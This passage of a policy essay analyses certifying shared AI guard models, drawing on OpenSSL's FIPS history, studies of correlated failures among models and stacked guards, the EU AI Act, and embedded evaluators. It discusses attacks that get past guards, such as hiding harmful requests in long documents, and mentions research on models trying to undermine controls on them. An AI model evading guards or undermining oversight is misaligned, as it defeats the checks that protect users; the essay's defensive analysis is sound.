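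The experiment covered only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misstating it.

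In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The researchers varied the model, the software around it and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

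Having several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of the expected gain.

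Some designers still assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, describes a system that runs a model several times, and its main calculation treats errors as independent because each run uses a different random seed. This is a poor default assumption, given the results for programs written by a single model.

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that nobody can check by testing whether extremely reliable programs fail independently. But guard models fail often enough that a laboratory can measure their shared failures with a few thousand requests.

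### OpenSSL's forks

Two groups forked OpenSSL in 2014, copying its code and developing their copies separately. Heartbleed prompted developers of the OpenBSD operating system to start LibreSSL that April. Google had begun its own clean-up of OpenSSL before the bug was known, and announced BoringSSL in June because its growing set of changes had become hard to maintain. Amazon later built AWS-LC from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code.

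| Fork | Maintainer | FIPS 140 validation |
|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | OpenBSD developers | None, since the developers removed the FIPS code |
| BoringSSL | Google | Core module only, with ten certificates from 2017 to 2024 |
| AWS-LC | Amazon | Core module only, with a FIPS 140-3 certificate since 2023 |

A new fork contains every undiscovered flaw in the code it copies. If Google had forked OpenSSL 1.0.1 in 2013, BoringSSL would have had Heartbleed too. LibreSSL's developers deleted about 90,000 lines in their first week, which removed any flaws in those lines but not in the code they kept. In 2022, eight years after LibreSSL split from OpenSSL, OpenSSL fixed a flaw that let a malformed certificate send a program into an endless loop, and LibreSSL had the same flaw.

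There seems to be no reliable current figure for how much code the forks share with OpenSSL. A count of identical lines would also be a poor measure of risk, because a programmer can rewrite a function and keep its mistake. A more useful measure would be how many of the flaws found in OpenSSL since the split also affected each fork.

The forks do provide variety in newer code. OpenSSL released its own QUIC implementation in 2023, so the nine QUIC flaws it announced between August and November 2026 were in code the forks had never copied.

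BoringSSL's *FIPS 140-3* page says that only the library's core, BoringCrypto, has been validated, and that three newer versions await NIST's review. Google treats the library's main branch as an update stream under FedRAMP's policy. A federal buyer can choose among validated modules from OpenSSL, Google and Amazon, but all three share a common ancestor. Network Security Services and wolfSSL began as separate projects, so a buyer who wants variety would do better to pair OpenSSL with one of them. Certificates should state a module's ancestry, since its name and vendor may not reveal it.

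### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models can resemble one another even if no company has copied another's code, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this similarity by taking multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

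| Data | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

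Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models make more similar errors as they improve. They found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. A laboratory that used an AI judge to label its test requests might therefore favour guards with the same blind spots as the judge, and certify several of them.

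Voting among models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 on 98.4%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that groups of three models were no safer than their best member.

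These results support blocking a request when any guard flags it, rather than taking a vote. If only one guard in three flags a harmful request, a majority vote lets it through.

Variety also gives only limited help to people whom a model wrongly rejects. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, expected if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, if one guard blocks a harmless question, other products may block it too.

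A buyer cannot use multiple-choice tests to judge how well two guards work together. Guards usually choose between "allowed" and "not allowed", so two guards that are both wrong about a request must agree. The buyer needs to know how often both miss the same harmful request, and a laboratory has to measure that directly.

### Tests of guards used together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for five guards that screen AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. The test had 560 actions that a guard should block. Four guards were AI models, and the fifth used 174 rules to search each action for dangerous patterns.

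Two of the AI guards, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. They missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about six if their mistakes had been independent. The rules missed 75 actions, more than either model, but Opus missed only seven of those.

| Guards in use | Dangerous actions missed, out of 560 |
|---|---|
| Opus alone | 59 (10.5%) |
| Opus and Haiku | 29 (5.2%) |
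| Opus and the rules | 7 (1.3%) |

Haiku caught about half of what Opus missed, and the rules caught nearly 90%. Yang found no clear advantage in choosing the second AI guard from a different company.

The rules probably did better here than they would in a new product, because their developers had tuned them on one of Yang's three sets of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third set, which mostly covered cloud computing and similar tasks, the rules alone missed 53%. Also, nobody in the test tried to evade the guards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

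A guard's own score poorly predicted how much it added to a group. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule list's miss rate by a fifth, but groups of three AI guards had already caught every extra action the list caught.

The results also depended on what happened to doubtful cases. One AI guard sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person for review. Adding this guard to the other three catches 21 more actions if those sent for review count as caught, but only 13 more if nobody is available to review them.

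Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the chance that two safeguards fail on the same request. If both have the same miss rate *p*, it becomes

chance that both miss = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same requests. Yang's figures for Opus and Haiku imply a correlation of about 0.43. With that correlation, two guards that each catch 95% of harmful requests would together miss 0.0025 + 0.43 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.023, or 2.3%. Independent guards would miss only 0.25%.

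Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks designed to get past them. The safeguards' failures were correlated, mostly because some harmful requests were easier to get through whatever the defence. Changing supplier can't remove that part of the correlation. The guard model cut the attacks' success rate from 74% to 3%, far more than the other six safeguards did, but 19% of attacks of a different kind got past it.

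A guard's origin is only a rough guide to which weaknesses it shares with other guards. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Aegis-Guard as a further-trained version of Meta's Llama Guard, so the two probably share many weaknesses. ShieldGemma and WildGuard were built on different models, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. Yet *LongGuard* (2026), which compares how 15 guards fail on very long inputs, puts both in its "total collapse" group. An attacker who hid a harmful request in a long document might get past both.

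### When to certify a second guard

The table gives a rough expectation for a product that already uses one guard and wants to add another.

| Second guard | Likely benefit |
|---|---|
| The same weights under another company's name | None |
| A further-trained version of the first guard | Small, unless the training covered something new |
| A different company's guard on a different base model | Moderate; it might catch about half of what the first misses |
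| A rule list or another non-AI filter | Large for the harms the rules cover, small for others |
| A guard for a language or file type that the first cannot handle | Large for those requests |

A laboratory should confirm the expectation by running every certified guard on the same requests and publishing how many each pair misses. It can do this without revealing the requests. Suppose Guard A misses 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and a company is choosing a partner for it:

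| Partner | Partner misses alone | Partner and Guard A both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guard B | 40 | 30 |
| Guard C | 80 | 10 |

Guard B is twice as accurate as Guard C, but Guard C is the better partner because its pair leaves 10 harmful requests unblocked, while Guard B's leaves 30. The company should also compare the two pairs' false alarms, and the laboratory should pay skilled testers to look for requests that get past both guards in a pair.

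A scheme should aim for at least two certified guards with different origins. At the earlier price of $300,000 for a shared validation, 100 vendors splitting the cost of the second guard would pay $3,000 each. A third or fourth is harder to justify unless it covers something the others don't or the failure of half the market would be intolerable.

A 50% limit like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would be risky in the first few years, because it could force buyers to use a worse guard. The scheme could start by publishing each guard's share of certified products, counting relabelled copies and closely related guards together. It could impose a limit only on services such as emergency lines, where simultaneous failure would be especially harmful.

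Products that can't afford to run two guards can keep the second installed but switched off, as the fallback in their incident plan.

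## Certifying a shared AI safety component today

The certified guard model in the earlier examples is hypothetical. At the end of 2026, no public scheme seems to test and certify guard models so that any product can rely on the result, as the CMVP does for cryptographic modules. Existing schemes certify a company's management, a finished application or a person's skills. In the newest arrangements, auditors work inside AI companies but issue no certificates.

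### What existing certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI work. To be certified, a company shows an outside certifier that it has suitable procedures, such as a risk review process and people responsible for it. The certifier does not measure how many harmful requests the company's guard model catches, so a well-run company could hold the certificate and still sell a poor guard model. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a 42001 certificate does not automatically mean a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

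*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a few other schemes. The company CertX certifies AI applications against published standards. Programmes from the engineering association IEEE and the German testing company TÜV SÜD mainly certify people who manage AI systems or check their quality. CertX's scheme is the closest to a product test, but an application's certificate does not help the next developer who uses the same guard.

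*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) concludes from pilot projects and expert interviews that current standards are inconsistent and largely private. The study was testing its own framework, which may have biased it toward finding existing standards inadequate. But its conclusion fits the schemes above, which examine such different things that a buyer could not use them to compare two guards.

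### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the closest thing to a compulsory scheme. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

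Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Regulators presume that a system meets a requirement in the Act if it meets the matching harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, which again covers how a company works.

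A draft cybersecurity standard, CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282*, matters more for guard models. It covers inputs designed to make a model give the wrong answer, which include requests reworded to get past a guard. The standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, though given their record it may be late.

The Act also uses the term "safety component", but in a narrow sense. AI that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. A guard that stops a medical device from recommending a dangerous dose could therefore be high-risk, unlike most guards in ordinary chatbots. The assessment covers the guard's use in that device, so another manufacturer could not simply reuse the result.

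Article 25 of the Act requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give its developer. It exempts most parts released under a free and open-source licence. A free guard model would probably be exempt, unless regulators treated it as a general-purpose model. The system's developer would then be in much the same position as a company that used OpenSSL in 2014, with full responsibility for its product and no contract with the people who wrote an important part of it.

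### What compliance costs a small developer

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Song (2026), writing for the Korean news site Wikitree, gives €29,300 per system per year. If the cost recurs every year, a developer would pay €146,500 per system over five years, far more than Mills's upper figure.

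For a company with annual revenue of €500,000 and one high-risk product, €29,300 is about 6% of revenue. With five such products it would be 29%. For a company with revenue of €100 million, the cost of one product would be about 0.03%. These estimates cover all compliance costs, not just the assessment, and are uncertain because most of the standards are unfinished.

The postponement gives small developers more time but does not by itself make compliance cheaper. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". That is a little harsh, since ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the same amendment also simplified some duties for smaller organisations.

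### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

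| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the Accord |

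Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the Accord "nonbinding". The auditors will examine six large companies, but the published dates do not require the auditors to test a guard model for use in other companies' products. A small developer who downloads Meta's free guard model would learn little about it from the news that Meta had hired an auditor.

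### The same assessor at two companies

Two of the six companies had already brought in outside assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named METR, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

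METR has worked with both companies for years. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments, which go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and include Chinese models tested without their makers' involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes the conflict of interest that NIST mentioned when laboratories missed the DUHK flaw, but it still needs the companies' permission to see inside them.

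Having one assessor at both companies makes their results easier to compare, and METR's staff can apply at one company what they learned at the other. But METR could also overlook the same kind of danger at both, as evaluators overlooked EUCLEAK for 14 years. Cryptography has 23 accredited laboratories, but one programme reviews all their reports, which creates a bottleneck. AI may end up with few assessors as well as few reviewers, because not many organisations have the necessary skills and a company will let only a few outsiders see its secrets.

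The assessors' access is also limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence it could show. Readers therefore know that something is missing, unlike the buyers of ROCA's secret key-generation code.

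Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

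Some of the projects are also short. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's own alignment tests. These investigations are useful, but none of them certifies a component that others can reuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise proposes that outsiders assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies.

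### Tests and proposals for guard models

Commercial testing companies have come closer to a scheme for guards. In March 2026, NSS Labs published a framework for testing AI guardrails, a broader term that includes guard models. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that it covers detection of hostile inputs, control of the data that leaves in outputs, and safeguards for AI agents. The tests should be independent and adversarial, and should reflect real use. F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft supported the work. All three sell guardrails, which gives them useful expertise but also an interest in tests that their products will pass.

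SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan for security products that inspect prompts. It distinguishes products that judge the intent of a request in context from older ones that match fixed patterns. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends that organisations test guardrails under normal and stressful conditions, including deliberate attacks, and document the results in a verification report. These documents contain much of what a laboratory would need, but no public authority accredits laboratories to test against them, reviews the laboratories' reports or keeps a list of approved versions.

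At the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome in October 2026, speakers proposed adapting Common Criteria to AI through a protection profile, a reusable list of security requirements for one type of product. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a profile made of modules that evaluators could use with many kinds of machine learning. Evaluations of AI security now concentrate on attacking the model. The speakers would instead have evaluators analyse vulnerabilities and run ordinary penetration tests, focusing on the AI-specific assets defined in the EU's draft cybersecurity standard.

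Two related international standards are in development. ISO/IEC 26160 will explain how to apply the Common Criteria requirements and evaluation methods to AI, according to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* gives the project's starting date as 3 February 2026, and so far it has only a working group's draft. ISO/IEC 25959 will apply the Common Criteria concept of "attack potential" to deep learning, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). Eight national standards bodies supported that project.

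Attack potential could be especially useful for guards. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it takes. Suppose a novice can get past Guard A in five minutes with a phrase from the internet, while an expert with a copy of the model's weights needs three months to get past Guard B. Both guards might catch 95% of the requests in an ordinary test. If certificates gave the level of attacker each guard could resist, a buyer could see the difference.

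Other speakers at the ICCC were less confident about extending Common Criteria. *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) asks whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way now that AI agents are spreading. *Everything AI and Common Criteria* warns that current evaluation methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems. *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) points out that AI also affects the certification of ordinary products, because manufacturers now use it to build software that human evaluators find hard to analyse with their usual resources.

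A more ambitious proposal would leave guard models out. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a new American agency that would approve the most powerful models at each of five stages, from the initial idea to the period after release. The plan covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and it regulates the models rather than the applications built on them. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A guard with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, calculations, less than 1% of the threshold.

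*Controllable AI* (2026) suggests that some certificates could offer mathematical guarantees rather than just test scores. A developer can overfit a model to a benchmark, whereas a mathematical guarantee holds for any mixture of prompts and comes with the conditions under which it can fail. So far, such guarantees cover only single features or layers of a model, or limited questions about what it can be made to do. Nobody can yet prove that a guard will catch every request for help with a crime, partly because nobody can define those requests mathematically. A guard's certificate would therefore have to rest on tests for now.

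### Whether vendors would share a guard for the same reasons

Vendors came to share cryptographic modules because of a buying rule, a high fixed cost and a free component they could reuse. Only the free component clearly exists for guard models.

| Pressure | Cryptographic modules | Guard models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying rule | Federal agencies must use validated modules | There seems to be none |
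| Fixed cost | About $50,000 for a simple module in 2016 | €23,850–40,400 by one estimate, but only for high-risk systems |
| Free component | OpenSSL | Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and others |

Although the costs look similar, the AI Act gives developers a much weaker reason to share a guard than FIPS 140 gives vendors to share a cryptographic module. A vendor that reuses OpenSSL's validated module avoids almost the whole cost of validation. A developer that reuses a guard may save some testing and paperwork, but must still assess its own high-risk system under the Act.

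Developers may still converge on one guard because it is free and good enough, as websites did with OpenSSL. They would then depend on it before it was certified. A rule requiring buyers to choose a certified guard could quickly deepen that dependence. Knowles reports that company boards and regulators are paying more attention to AI safeguards, and a few large customers could create much the same pressure as a government rule by requiring one certificate in their contracts.

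### One guard model in 200 products

Suppose a company releases a free guard model and 200 products use it, including chatbots, homework helpers and customer service tools. The scheme certifies this model and a second guard from an unrelated developer. The costs below use the assumptions from earlier examples, plus a guess of $5,000 for testing each new version.

| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
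| Certificates for two guards | $600,000 |
| Checks on how 200 products use their guard | $1,000,000 |
| Tests of 34 new versions, 17 for each guard | $170,000 |
| Two full-time emergency staff | $400,000 |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | $130,000 |
| Total | $2,300,000 |

Split equally, the cost would be $11,500 per product at first and $8,500 in later years, when no new certificates are needed. Certifying 200 whole applications separately would cost at least $10 million. A bank could easily pay $11,500, but it would be a serious expense for a two-person company that makes a homework app. If the companies behind the 20 largest products paid $60,000 per product, the share for each of the other 180 would fall to about $6,100.

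Somebody has to provide the first $600,000 before there is a certificate to charge for. A government department that needs the guard is the obvious candidate, as DARPA was for OpenSSL. The guard's maker could contribute, but the scheme should choose and pay the laboratory. Anyone could download the guard for free, but only products that register and pay could advertise that they use a certified guard. This would prevent much of the free riding that delayed OpenSSL's validation in 2010.

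The certificate would cover the guard's weights together with particular policies, thresholds and languages. Suppose 150 of the products use the standard policy, 30 use a stricter one for children and 20 use policies written by their own developers. Certifying the first two policies would serve 180 products, or 90%. The developers of the other 20 could pay to have their policies tested or use the guard without claiming that it is certified.

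A new version would come out every three weeks and go through automatic tests under a plan approved in advance. The laboratory's test set may not resemble every product's traffic, so ten varied products should install the version a few days before the rest. If the new version wrongly flags 3% of harmless requests instead of 2%, a product that receives a million harmless requests a day will block 10,000 more of them, and its owner should notice. The scheme could then give the other products 30 days from release to install each version. At most three versions would be in use at once, which would make an emergency fix much easier to test and distribute.

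When someone finds a phrase that gets past the guard, the maker must warn all 200 owners. In the Heartbleed experiment, about one email in nine bounced. At that rate, about 22 owners would miss an emailed warning. With two addresses for each product, only two or three would miss it if the failures were independent. Often they won't be, because a company that changes its name or closes may lose both addresses. One contact should therefore be a telephone number.

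Before telling owners to switch, the emergency staff should try the phrase on the second guard. The two models may have learned the same mistake. If so, switching would waste time, and the owners should limit their services instead.

The second guard also needs regular customers, or its developer will have little reason to keep improving it. The scheme could offer a discount to the owners of 40 products that use it as their main guard. A flaw in the popular guard would then affect 160 products instead of 200. But if those 160 all switched to the second guard on the same afternoon, its traffic would grow fivefold, from about 460 requests a second to 2,300, assuming a million requests a day per product. A supplier that runs the guard on its own servers would need to reserve that capacity, while products with suitable computers could keep their own copies. Owners should test the switch in small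 groups at least once a year.

### The case for certifying it and the case against

The best argument for certifying this guard is that 200 products already depend on it. Few small developers could afford to have it properly tested on their own, but a $300,000 certificate split 200 ways costs each of them $1,500. The scheme would also provide the register, the emergency staff and the tested alternative that OpenSSL's users lacked in 2014. Without certification, the products would still depend on the guard, but there would be no common test or reliable way to reach every owner.

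The best argument against certification is that a guard may be the wrong thing to certify. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which sells its expertise in this area, was writing about dangerous behaviour inside AI companies, but the point also applies to chatbots. An excellent guard does little good if the application ignores its warnings. Buyers could treat the certificate as proof that the whole product is safe and stop asking about its other parts, as Hurst believes they do with cryptography.

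A certificate could also make the dependence worse. Developers who would have tried different guards might all choose the certified one, giving attackers a more valuable target. If a government then required certification, a new company with a better guard might have to wait months to make its first sale.

These objections are stronger against a buying rule than against testing the guard. The checks on each product address part of Apollo's objection, but their $5,000 price is a guess and nobody has tried them at scale. A government could therefore begin by paying for tests, publishing the results and running the register. It should wait to require certified guards until at least two unrelated ones have passed and checks on real products have shown how often applications act on a guard's warnings.
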